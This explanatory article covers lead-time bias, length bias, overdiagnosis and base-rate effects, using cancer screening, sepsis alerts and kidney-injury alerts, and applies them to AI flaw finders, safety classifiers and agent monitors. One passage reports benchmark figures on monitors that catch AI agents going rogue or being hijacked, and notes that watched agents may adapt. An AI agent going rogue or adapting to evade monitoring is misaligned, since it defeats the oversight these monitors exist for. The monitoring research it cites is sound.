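# Lead-time bias, overdiagnosis and related errors in evaluating AI systems that detect problems

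## Why finding more problems is not the same as preventing harm

A detection system is any system, AI or not, that produces flags, alerts or findings someone may act on. Examples include a mammogram and an AI program that searches software for security flaws or screens chatbot conversations for dangerous requests. The outcome is the harm people use the system to reduce, such as deaths, injuries or successful attacks. Outcomes are slow to appear and hard to observe, while flags are easy to count, so developers and buyers tend to judge the systems by how many flags they produce. Doctors long judged cancer screening, the testing of people without symptoms, in much the same way. Epidemiologists then worked out how rising detection can look like success even when nobody is better off.

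Lung cancer among women in Taiwan is a disputed example of overdiagnosis. From the mid-2000s, Taiwanese hospitals promoted low-dose CT scans of the chest to healthy women, fewer than 5% of whom smoked. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, used the national cancer registry to study lung cancer among some 12 million women between 2004 and 2018. Early-stage cancers rose more than sixfold, from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 women. Late-stage cancers went from 18.7 to 19.3 per 100,000, though they should have become rarer if the scans were catching tumours that would otherwise have grown and spread. Deaths from lung cancer fell only from 17 to 16 per 100,000. Yet the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis more than doubled, from 18% for 2004 to 40% for 2013, and chest operations on women rose from about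 800 a year in 2000 to 8,000 in 2018.

Gao and colleagues estimate that 7,000 to 12,000 women were diagnosed with a lung cancer that would never have troubled them. The estimate assumes that the true rate of lung cancer held steady. Xu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers*, doubt this because air pollution and other causes besides tobacco may have raised the true rate while new drugs kept deaths down. If so, some of the extra early cancers were dangerous and finding them did some good. Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They think exposure to pollution fell, and they argue that a real rise in disease would have appeared at every stage, not only the earliest. Trials of scanning people who have never smoked are still running in Japan and China, so the size of the effect is still unknown. But Xu and colleagues also accept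 that some of the additional tumours are harmless, and a sixfold increase in early cancers does not measure lives saved under either explanation.

### The chain from detection to outcome

A detection system prevents harm only if a problem exists, the system detects it, someone acts on the detection, and the action changes the outcome. A count of detections measures only the second of these conditions. For example, *Cancer Survival Rates Are Misleading* (Downey, 2026) explains that catching a cancer early does good only if the cancer would otherwise have caused disease and death, a treatment exists that prevents this, and the benefit outweighs the cost of the extra screening.

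The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues recommendations on screening, organises its evidence reviews around a diagram of this kind. The population to be screened is on the left, health outcomes are on the right, and each arrow between them represents a question that needs its own evidence. The task force notes in its guidance that a test's sensitivity or specificity "is not itself an outcome", and it gives less weight to changes a patient cannot feel, such as lower cholesterol, than to changes in illness or death. One long arrow runs directly from population to outcomes. It represents studies that randomly assign people to screening or no screening and then count the outcomes. If such studies are solid, reviewers may not need to establish each intermediate link.

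A detection system can succeed on early measures and fail on later ones. The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England to learn whether adding a multi-cancer blood test to ordinary screening finds cancers sooner. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that doctors diagnosed more stage 1 and 2 cancers and fewer stage 4 cancers in the tested group, but there was no difference in stage 3 and 4 cancers combined. The trial therefore missed its main outcome, which measured how advanced the cancers were rather than how many people died.

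Software flaws often go unfixed after they are found. Penligent, a security vendor, cites a dashboard on which the AI company Anthropic tracks the flaws it reports to open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. Some of the rest were presumably recent, and projects may have fixed others without telling anyone, so these figures probably overstate the gap. Still, an unpatched flaw is as open to attackers after its discovery as before. *The AI Asymmetry* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises a report in which the credit-rating firm Moody's describes a growing gap between finding flaws and fixing them, which leaves many organisations more exposed.

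Finding more problems sometimes does prevent harm. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes the National Lung Screening Trial, in which heavy smokers received either CT scans or chest X-rays. After about seven years, 1.7% of the X-ray group had died of lung cancer, compared with 1.3% of the CT group. Taiwan's hospitals used the same kind of scan, but on people at far lower risk of dying from what it would find.

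### Survival and mortality

A tumour starts out too small for any test to find. Later it becomes detectable, and later still it causes symptoms that send the patient to a doctor. Epidemiologists call the length of the detectable period between those two points the sojourn time. A scan that finds the tumour during this period brings the diagnosis forward by the time left until symptoms would have appeared. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* defines this gain as the lead time.

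A mortality rate is the number of people who die of a disease in a given period, divided by the whole population, diagnosed or not. A survival rate is the share of diagnosed patients still alive a fixed time after diagnosis, usually five years. *Survival & Mortality*, an explainer on cancer statistics, says that mortality is tied to death, while survival is tied to a diagnosis. Anything that changes who receives a diagnosis, or when, will therefore change the survival rate, even if every patient dies on the same day they would have died anyway.

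Gao and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. If 20 of 100 lung cancer patients are alive after five years, the survival rate is 20%. If scanning adds 25 people whose tumours would never have harmed them, and all 25 are alive five years later, survival rises to 45 out of 125, or 36%, even though the same number of people, 80, have died. In Taiwan, diagnoses among women rose by 28% between 2004 and 2013. If all of those extra cases were harmless, they would raise survival from 18% to about 36%, most of the way to the 40% that the registry recorded.

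The split also appeared in a randomised trial, which does not depend on reading trends. In the 1970s the Mayo Lung Project divided 9,211 male smokers into two groups. It offered one group a chest X-ray and a sputum test every four months for six years, and advised the other to have the tests once a year. Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011) report in *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results* that the screened group had more cancers and longer survival after diagnosis, but that deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, even after 20 years. *Lung Cancer Screening*, a review of American practice, reports 122 lung cancer deaths among the screened men and 115 among the others.

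Researchers still disagree about why. When Shi and colleagues simulated the trial, their model fit no better with harmless tumours added, but it did fit better when they assumed that the screened men had started out at higher risk. That chance difference in risk could have hidden a real benefit. However, they also cite an earlier analysis that adjusted for four known risk factors and still supported the original finding. The longer survival could not settle this disagreement.

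Downey shows that a table of survival rates by cancer stage can look much the same whether or not early treatment works. The paper simulates 10,000 tumours passing through three stages and assumes that treatment has no effect, so a diagnosis only starts the five-year clock. Five-year survival in the simulation was 95% for tumours found while still localised, 72% for those that had spread nearby and 17% for those that had spread to distant organs. The actual American figures for colon cancer are 91%, 74% and 16%. The model has seven adjustable parameters and only five numbers to match, so a good fit is easy to get, and Downey does not conclude that colon cancer treatment is useless.

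Survival rates do have some value. Downey quotes a 2010 paper by Frank Lichtenberg, who found that better therapy accounts for part of their long-run rise and thought their critics were too harsh. In the United States, survival and mortality have lately improved together. The Cancer Letter's *With five-year cancer survival at an all-time high* (2026) also reports that the death rate has fallen every year since 1991. But we need the death rate to know that the news is good. Many doctors miss this. In a survey of 412 primary care physicians that the National Cancer Institute describes, 76% took improved five-year survival as proof that a screening test saves lives, almost as many as the 81% who took lower mortality as proof. About half thought that finding more cancers was proof enough.

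Epidemiologists have names for the errors involved. Lead-time bias is the error of treating earlier detection as a benefit when the outcome and its date are unchanged. Length bias arises because periodic tests detect a disproportionate share of slow-growing tumours. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a real problem that would never have caused harm. The last error is to trust a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour stage that replaces the outcome because it is quicker to observe, when improving the measure does not improve the outcome.

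### How often a flag is right

Those errors arise even when every detection is correct, and many detections are not. The standard vocabulary, which the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Screening Overview (PDQ®)* sets out for cancer tests, carries over to any detection system:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the system flags. Engineers call it recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone.
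- A **false positive** is a flag on something that is not an instance of the problem. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system flags, or one minus the specificity.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are correct. Engineers call it precision.

Positive predictive value, the share of a system's flags that are correct, depends on the base rate (how common the problem is) as well as on the system's sensitivity and specificity. When the problem is rare, it can be very low even if sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% examines one million items, of which 100 are true cases. It flags 95 of the true cases and about 5,000 of the other 999,900 items, so 95 of its roughly 5,095 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

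Raising sensitivity so that the system caught all 100 cases would increase the share of correct flags only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would increase it to 16%. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any item is a true case multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 0.5, or 190, and the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is correct are about 1 to 53. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, shows that at a base rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 99 is needed for even half the flags to be correct. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, it would have to be 9,999.

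Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from real intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that people would then ignore all the alarms, including the genuine ones.

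Base rates explain some surprising differences between real tests. *Lung Cancer Screening and Interception* reports a Taiwanese study of CT scans in people who had smoked little or never. The scans had a sensitivity of 92.1% and a specificity of 84.6%, but only 14.0% of positive scans were correct, because only 2.6% of participants had lung cancer. The Galleri blood test caught only about a third of cancers, but around half of its positive results were correct. Its false-positive rate, just under 0.5%, was close to that of the imaginary system above. The difference between Galleri's results and that system's comes mostly from the base rate, which was roughly one person in a hundred in the Galleri trial, judging by its figures.

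Benchmarks for AI detection systems often contain a far higher share of true cases than the systems will meet in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models detect invented scientific references. If 2% of references were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. The paper also points out, in defence of benchmarks, that the ranking of the tools stays the same at any base rate, even though the share of correct flags changes.

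### Three kinds of AI detection system

Vulnerability finders search software for flaws that an attacker could use. Older tools called fuzzers feed a program random inputs to see what breaks. Newer ones read the code and reason about it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 studies past fixes to find similar mistakes. Outright false reports may be a shrinking part of the problem. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, told Michigan Public (2026) that almost all the bad reports had disappeared. He estimated that about one report in ten described a security vulnerability and that most of the others described real but lesser bugs.

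Safety classifiers check the requests that people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and block those they class as harmful. They almost always work at low base rates, meaning that few of the requests or answers they check are harmful. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how often a model's safeguards fail, describes a deployed model's traffic as overwhelmingly benign, with a small group of hostile users.

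Monitoring systems watch the behaviour of people or AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as it unfolds, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors of AI misbehaviour by how much they miss and how often they raise a false alarm, both of which measure the detection link. In *StepShield* (2026), where 8.1% of the agents' runs had gone rogue, 60% of the alerts from a language model acting as judge were correct, against 9% for a monitor that matched fixed patterns. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector, at a 2% rate of attack, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts was 11.7% when all the harmless activity was plainly benign, but 3.9% when all of it resembled an attack, so a false-positive rate measured on plainly benign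 activity makes a system look better than it would on harder cases.

The table matches the parts of the screening story to these systems by analogy. The pairings do not come from research on the systems.

| In cancer screening | Vulnerability finder | Safety classifier | Monitoring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | A flaw that an attacker could use | A request that would help someone do harm | Dangerous conduct by a person or an AI agent |
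| Symptom | An attack through the flaw, or its discovery by someone else | Signs of the harmful plan outside the conversation | Damage that people notice without an alert |
| Treatment | A patch that users install | A refusal, or the closing of an account | Someone steps in and stops the conduct |
| Death | Losses from a successful attack | The injury, fraud or attack that the answer would have aided | The injury, loss or breach |
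| Where the match is loose | Attackers choose which flaws to use, and a published finding may inform them | The request lasts seconds, and the user can try another model | The conduct may be one sudden act, and whoever is under watch may adapt |

The comparison with medical screening fits vulnerability finders best. A flaw can sit in code for years before anyone exploits it, so it has a detectable period in nearly the medical sense, and a patch removes it much as surgery removes a tumour. The comparison fits safety classifiers worst, because a blocked request has no long silent phase and the counterpart of the disease may be the user's intention, which a refusal does not change.

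## Lead-time bias: when earlier detection changes nothing

Lead time adds directly to a patient's measured survival, the time from diagnosis to death. If early treatment does not postpone death, then:

measured survival = survival after the usual date of diagnosis + lead time

The usual date is the day on which symptoms would have led to a diagnosis anyway. If early treatment does postpone death, the sum has a third part:

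measured survival = survival after the usual date, without early treatment + lead time + time gained

Only the time added to a patient's life is a benefit to the patient. Lead-time bias is the error of also counting the lead time, which is how much earlier the problem was detected. Records of diagnoses and deaths give only the total time from diagnosis to death, and two patients with the same total may have gained very different amounts of life.

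The National Cancer Institute illustrates this with a man who sees a doctor about a cough and weight loss, is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67 and dies at 70. He survives for three years after diagnosis, and the five-year survival rate in a group of men like him is 0%. If a scan had found the tumour when he was 60 and he had still died at 70, his measured survival would be ten years, the original three plus a lead time of seven, and the five-year survival rate would be 100%. If early treatment had instead kept him alive until 72, his measured survival would be twelve years, but only two of the nine additional years would be time gained. The five-year survival rate would again be 100%, so it would be the same whether or not the scan had helped him.

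Doctors see the longer survival firsthand, which makes the error hard to resist. Donald Berry, a biostatistician, told the institute about an oncologist whose breast cancer patients used to die within five years of diagnosis. The oncologist said that since mammography arrived, patients were still coming back after 15 years, so screening was obviously very effective. Berry replied that lead time could explain the whole difference.

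When researchers have no randomised trial to rely on, they sometimes estimate the lead time and subtract it. One method, which Duffy and colleagues published in 2008, assumes that a silent tumour is equally likely to start causing symptoms in any given month, however long it has been there. *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes*, a study of bowel cancer, gives the formula:

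expected lead time = (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here t is the time from diagnosis until the patient was last known to be alive, and λ is one divided by the mean sojourn time, the average length of the detectable period. The study's estimate of the mean sojourn time for bowel cancer is 4.86 years. For a patient who is alive five years after screening found the tumour, the formula gives an expected lead time of about 3.1 years. Subtracting this leaves about 1.9 years to compare with the survival of patients who were diagnosed after developing symptoms.

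The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the sojourn time, which is hard to observe because doctors rarely leave a tumour untreated to see when symptoms begin. *Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* uses estimates from earlier research of 3.7 years for women in their fifties and 3.9 for women in their sixties. *Impact of Barrett oesophagus diagnoses and endoscopies on oesophageal cancer survival*, a British study of people who have their gullets checked regularly for cancer, treats the mean sojourn time as unknown and tries values from two to seven years. In the formula above, that range would give a five-year survivor a lead time of between 1.8 and 3.6 years. Randomised trials avoid the problem because, as *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* explains, researchers can measure survival from the date they assign people to a group, or simply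 compare death rates.

### When an earlier warning is worth having

The same arithmetic applies, by analogy, to a monitoring system. For example, an intruder in a company's network is going to steal its customer records on day 100. The company's old system would flag the intruder on day 90, and its new one does so on day 60. The time between the flag and the theft rises from 10 days to 40, so the seller of the new system can truthfully advertise four times as much warning.

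The new system changes the outcome only if the company needs between 10 and 40 days to read the flag, investigate and shut the intruder out. If it needs 5 days, the old system already gave enough warning. If it needs 60 days, the theft happens under either system.

Suppose the company faces 100 such intrusions. It could deal with 70 of them within 10 days, 12 would take between 10 and 40 days, and 18 would take longer. The new system prevents 12 more thefts. The company could have prevented the same 12 with its old system by responding faster, so the number of days of warning is little help in deciding whether to buy a better detector or hire more investigators.

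When a harm builds up gradually, every hour of warning may help. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seems to work this way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Lead time is valuable in such cases if staff use it.

The example also assumes that nobody would have noticed the intruder without a monitor. If an engineer had already spotted the intruder on day 55, neither system would have provided any lead time. The date on which people would have found the problem themselves is easy to get wrong, and it matters a great deal in hospitals.

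### Kidney-injury alerts

Hospital early-warning systems read patients' electronic records and alert staff when someone appears to be getting worse. They are a good way to test the value of lead time because any harm usually follows within hours or weeks, hospitals record it, and researchers can show staff the alerts for some patients and hide them for others.

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is common in hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms at first. They diagnose it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind described a model that predicted the condition up to 48 hours ahead. DeepMind built and tested it on the records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model predicted 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis,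 with two false alerts for every true one. In about half of the false alerts, the patient did develop a kidney injury during the same stay, but outside the 48-hour window. Because DeepMind used past records, no doctor acted on the warnings. The results show how much lead time a hospital might have had, but not what doctors could have done with it.

DeepMind had also worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on Streams, an app that alerted specialists when a blood test showed a kidney injury. Streams relied on a standard National Health Service rule and did not predict anything. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency patients before and after the app arrived, and used a second hospital without the app as a check. The share of cases that doctors failed to recognise fell from 12.4%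 to 3.3%. The typical time doctors took to deal with drugs that were harming the kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. Yet the researchers found no sudden improvement in kidney recovery, survival or any other outcome they tracked.

The study was too small to rule out a real effect, since its margin of error for the odds of recovery ran from a 44% fall to an 87% rise. The Royal Free was also already doing better than the national average, which left less room to improve. One explanation that Connell and colleagues offer involves lead time. Creatinine rises only some time after kidney damage, and many emergency patients had probably suffered that damage well before they reached the hospital. Even an alert that brought a specialist within minutes could therefore come too late.

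A larger, randomised trial also found no benefit. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied 6,030 adults with the condition in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a patient's creatinine had risen far enough, a program decided at random whether doctors would see a pop-up alert each time they opened the patient's record. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. The alerts changed what doctors did only slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the others, and added the injury to the patient's problem list for 70% of the alert group and 63% of the others.

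At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. Wilson and colleagues looked for possible causes, including excess fluids and fatigue from too many alerts, but could not explain the difference. They think it is unlikely to be due to chance, but they treat it as a hypothesis for others to test because it comes from a secondary analysis of a small part of the trial.

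Other studies of these alerts have also not shown that they reduce deaths. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier randomised trial with about 2,400 patients, which found no difference in a combined measure of kidney function, dialysis and death. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but kidney injuries were less likely to worsen in patients whose doctors received alerts.

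These results do not refute DeepMind's model. In the trial by Wilson and colleagues, patients typically entered about half an hour after their injury met the diagnostic criteria, whereas DeepMind's warnings would have come as much as two days before it did. The extra time could help only if doctors could do something effective with it, and Wilson and colleagues describe the condition as "lacking proven strategies for its mitigation". They mention one promising exception, a successful alert for children that identifies drugs harmful to the kidneys while the patient is still taking them. An early warning might help patients on such drugs most.

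### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicion

Sepsis is a better candidate for early warning because treatments exist and seem to work better when they start sooner. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, developed a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on past patients. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

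Besides the model's low accuracy, the timing of its correct predictions was a problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this timing in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The paper calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time excluding more of the late predictions.

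| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the official criteria. When the researchers counted only predictions made before any of these orders, the model did no better than guessing. Its alerts were correct 5% of the time, about as often as if the hospital had picked patients at random.

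The lead-time formula helps to explain the drop. Lead time ends when the problem would usually be discovered, and researchers who evaluate sepsis models typically set that point at the moment the patient meets the official criteria. Doctors often discover the problem sooner. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics four hours before the patient meets the criteria, and the alert appears an hour after the order. The alert has a lead time of three hours when measured against the criteria, but none in practice. Epic's model was especially prone to this error because antibiotics were among its inputs. A doctor's decision to treat could raise the score, making the model appear to have predicted what the doctor already knew.

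The gap between official onset and the start of treatment may be wide. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases of sepsis and chose when to start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. If doctors on the wards acted that early, a model that predicted the official onset six hours ahead would alert them an hour after they had started treatment. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

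Kamran and colleagues' last count somewhat understates the model's value. Less data is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record before the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. The AUC of a simple model that the researchers built without using clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Missing data therefore explains part of the decline in Epic's model, although that decline was larger. Some of the discarded alerts might also have been useful reminders, because a blood test does not guarantee timely treatment.

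Later tests of Epic's model have had mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median lead time of zero minutes in two emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of cases. Epic had by then released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 stays in four American health systems and reports an AUC of between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version, which raised many alerts, a low share of them correct. That AUC is higher than the 0.63 found earlier for the first version. But a high AUC alone does not show that alerts reach doctors before they suspect sepsis, since the first version also reached 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction.

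### Trials that counted deaths

Many studies of machine-learned alerts measure detection but not what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured patient outcomes after a hospital began using the alerts. In early 2026 a children's hospital tested P-WIN, a learned alert for intensive care, on 1,005 patients. According to *P-WIN deployment*, the system detected 73% of 99 critical events, such as resuscitations and emergency intubations, between one and 24 hours ahead. An older automated tool detected 39%, and staff meetings to discuss patients at risk identified 23%. The study's main measures were detection and the number of alerts, not patient outcomes. An hour's notice may be enough to prepare for an intubation but not to prevent it.

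Two large trials did measure deaths, and both reported fewer of them. The first, SCREEN, tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021 (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The alert used a fixed rule with no machine learning. It went off if a patient showed two of three signs within 12 hours: rapid breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. All the wards started with the alert hidden, and the researchers then made it visible to groups of wards in random order (a stepped-wedge design). The rule kept running while the alert was hidden, so the trial compared wards that had the same detection system but differed in whether staff could see its alerts. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts, after statistical adjustment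 (margin of error 7% to 23%).

The benefit disappears without the adjustment. Critical Care Reviews points out that 3.2% of patients died when the alert was visible and 3.1% when it was hidden. Some adjustment was necessary, because visible alerts came later by design and the Covid-19 pandemic arrived in the meantime. On admission, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had Covid-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the conclusion depends on whether the statistical model removed the effects of the pandemic correctly. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts also had 24% higher odds of an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of catching *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause. Sensible Medicine, a medical commentary site, criticises the journal article for never discussing whether such a small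 absolute effect matters to patients.

If the alerts did save lives, earlier detection is unlikely to be the reason, because the first alert came about 23 hours after a patient reached the ward when alerts were visible and about 19 hours after when they were hidden. The response did differ, with staff giving intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of the patients who had set off a visible alert, compared with 6.8% of those who had set off a hidden one. The hospitals seem to have done the equivalent of speeding up the investigators in the intruder example while keeping the same detector.

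The second trial tested a machine-learned alert system called CONCERN and found a difference in deaths that is visible in the raw figures. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual, and Liu reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a page by the team that developed the system, puts the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6%. Patients also went home sooner, but unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Those transfers may have helped save lives by bringing patients closer to treatment, but the trial tested the system as a whole and cannot isolate their effect.

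CONCERN relies on the suspicions of staff even more openly than Epic's model did. It tracks how often and when nurses check on a patient, because they look in more often on patients who worry them. The worried nurse and the doctor who can order treatment are different people, so an alert that gives the nurse no lead time can still give the doctor several hours. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes the purpose as making nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. By the standard that Kamran and colleagues applied, such a model might still seem to predict only what somebody already knows. Epic's alerts, by contrast, often went to people who were already acting, because much of the model's signal came from doctors' own orders.

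Smaller trials have mostly measured how quickly patients receive treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, covers four studies of sepsis alerts, and the two that reported an effect on deaths did not assign patients at random. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, an early-warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, these patients typically spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the flag.

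The review also describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand, with 574 sepsis patients. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the typical wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, treating patients four minutes sooner would lower it by about 0.3% in relative terms, far too little for a trial of that size to detect.

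## Length bias: why periodic checks find the slow problems

Lead time makes a detection system look better even when the problems it finds are typical. Periodic checks add a separate distortion because they disproportionately find slow problems. A tumour that causes no symptoms for two years will be present at a yearly scan, while one that causes symptoms within a month will probably do so between scans. *The screening mammography paradox* (Berry, 2008) compares this to looking up and seeing a shooting star, which is more likely to be one with a long arc. Slow tumours also tend to be less dangerous, so patients whose cancers are found by a scan will live longer on average than other cancer patients, even if treatment does nothing for them.

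### How long the problems found would have lasted

Suppose 20 new problems begin every month. Half of them last one month before they become apparent, and half last 23 months. At any given moment, the 10 short problems that began in the past month are present, and so are the 230 long ones that began in the past 23 months. A perfect check finds all 240, and about 96% of them are long, even though short and long problems begin equally often.

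The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let f(t) be the share of all problems that last for a time t. Such a problem is present at the check only if it began within the preceding t, so the number present is proportional to t × f(t). Dividing by the mean duration of all problems, μ, makes the shares add up to one:

share of the problems found that last for time t = t × f(t) / μ

Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, give this formula for any quantity that people sample in proportion to its size. When the quantity is the length of a disease, it holds only if new cases begin at a steady rate, an assumption that *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data* (2025) states explicitly. Multiplying each duration by its share and adding up gives the mean of t² divided by μ. The mean of t² equals μ² + σ², where σ² is the variance of the durations, so:

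mean duration of the problems found = μ + σ²/μ

In the example, μ is 12 months and σ is 11 months, so the problems found last an average of 12 + 121/12, or about 22.1 months, nearly twice the average for all problems. The bias grows as the durations vary more. If every problem lasted equally long, σ would be zero and there would be no length bias.

### Why subtracting the lead time is not enough

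Lead-time bias comes from measuring the same patient's survival from an earlier date. Even if researchers could subtract the lead time exactly, length bias would remain, because patients with screen-detected tumours have slower-growing tumours, on average, than the patients they are compared with.

Berry was commenting on a British study of breast cancer. The study found that women whose tumours were detected by screening did better than women who came to the doctor with symptoms, even when their tumours had the same stage and the same score on a standard index of prognosis. Berry explains that adjusting for such factors removes at least some of the lead-time bias but leaves the length bias, because two tumours that look identical may grow at different speeds. Berry considers length bias the more important of the two in breast cancer.

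Length bias is not always large. Catalog of Bias' *Length time bias* describes a study of patients with cancer of the gullet, some of whom had already been diagnosed with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can precede the cancer. Correcting for lead time changed the apparent advantage of the earlier diagnosis, but correcting for length bias as well made no further difference. Such corrections rest on strong assumptions. A randomised trial avoids these assumptions if it counts everyone assigned to screening, including people whose cancers appeared between scans.

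The two biases also compound each other. A check falls at a random point in a problem's life, on average halfway through. In the example, the problems found at the first check last 22.1 months on average, so their average lead time is about 11 months. Half of all problems last only one month, and most of those would start and end between yearly checks.

### First rounds, later rounds and interval cases

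The first check finds all the problems that have built up. If people then remove everything it found, later checks find only problems that have begun since. The table shows what happens in the example if every check is perfect.

| Check | Short problems found | Long problems found | Share that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 10 | 230 | 96% |
| Each later check, one a year | 10 | 120 | 92% |
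| Each later check, one a month | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A fall from 240 finds to 130 at the second yearly check does not mean that the problem has become rarer or the check worse. New problems still begin at 20 a month. *A note on the catch-up time method* explains that epidemiologists estimate the mean sojourn time by comparing the detection rate at the first screening with the rate at which cases appear without screening. Here, dividing 240 by 20 a month gives the correct figure of 12 months.

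Frequent checks reduce length bias, and monthly checks eliminate it in the example. The effect is less clear in real screening programmes. *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, a study of tumours found by mammography, cites the theory that length bias is greatest in the first round and may almost vanish by the third if the interval between rounds is short. Later rounds should then contain a larger share of aggressive tumours. But in the study's data the first-round tumours were larger overall, which is evidence against such a shift. More than half of the later cases came from the second round, and the interval may have been too long to catch the fastest tumours.

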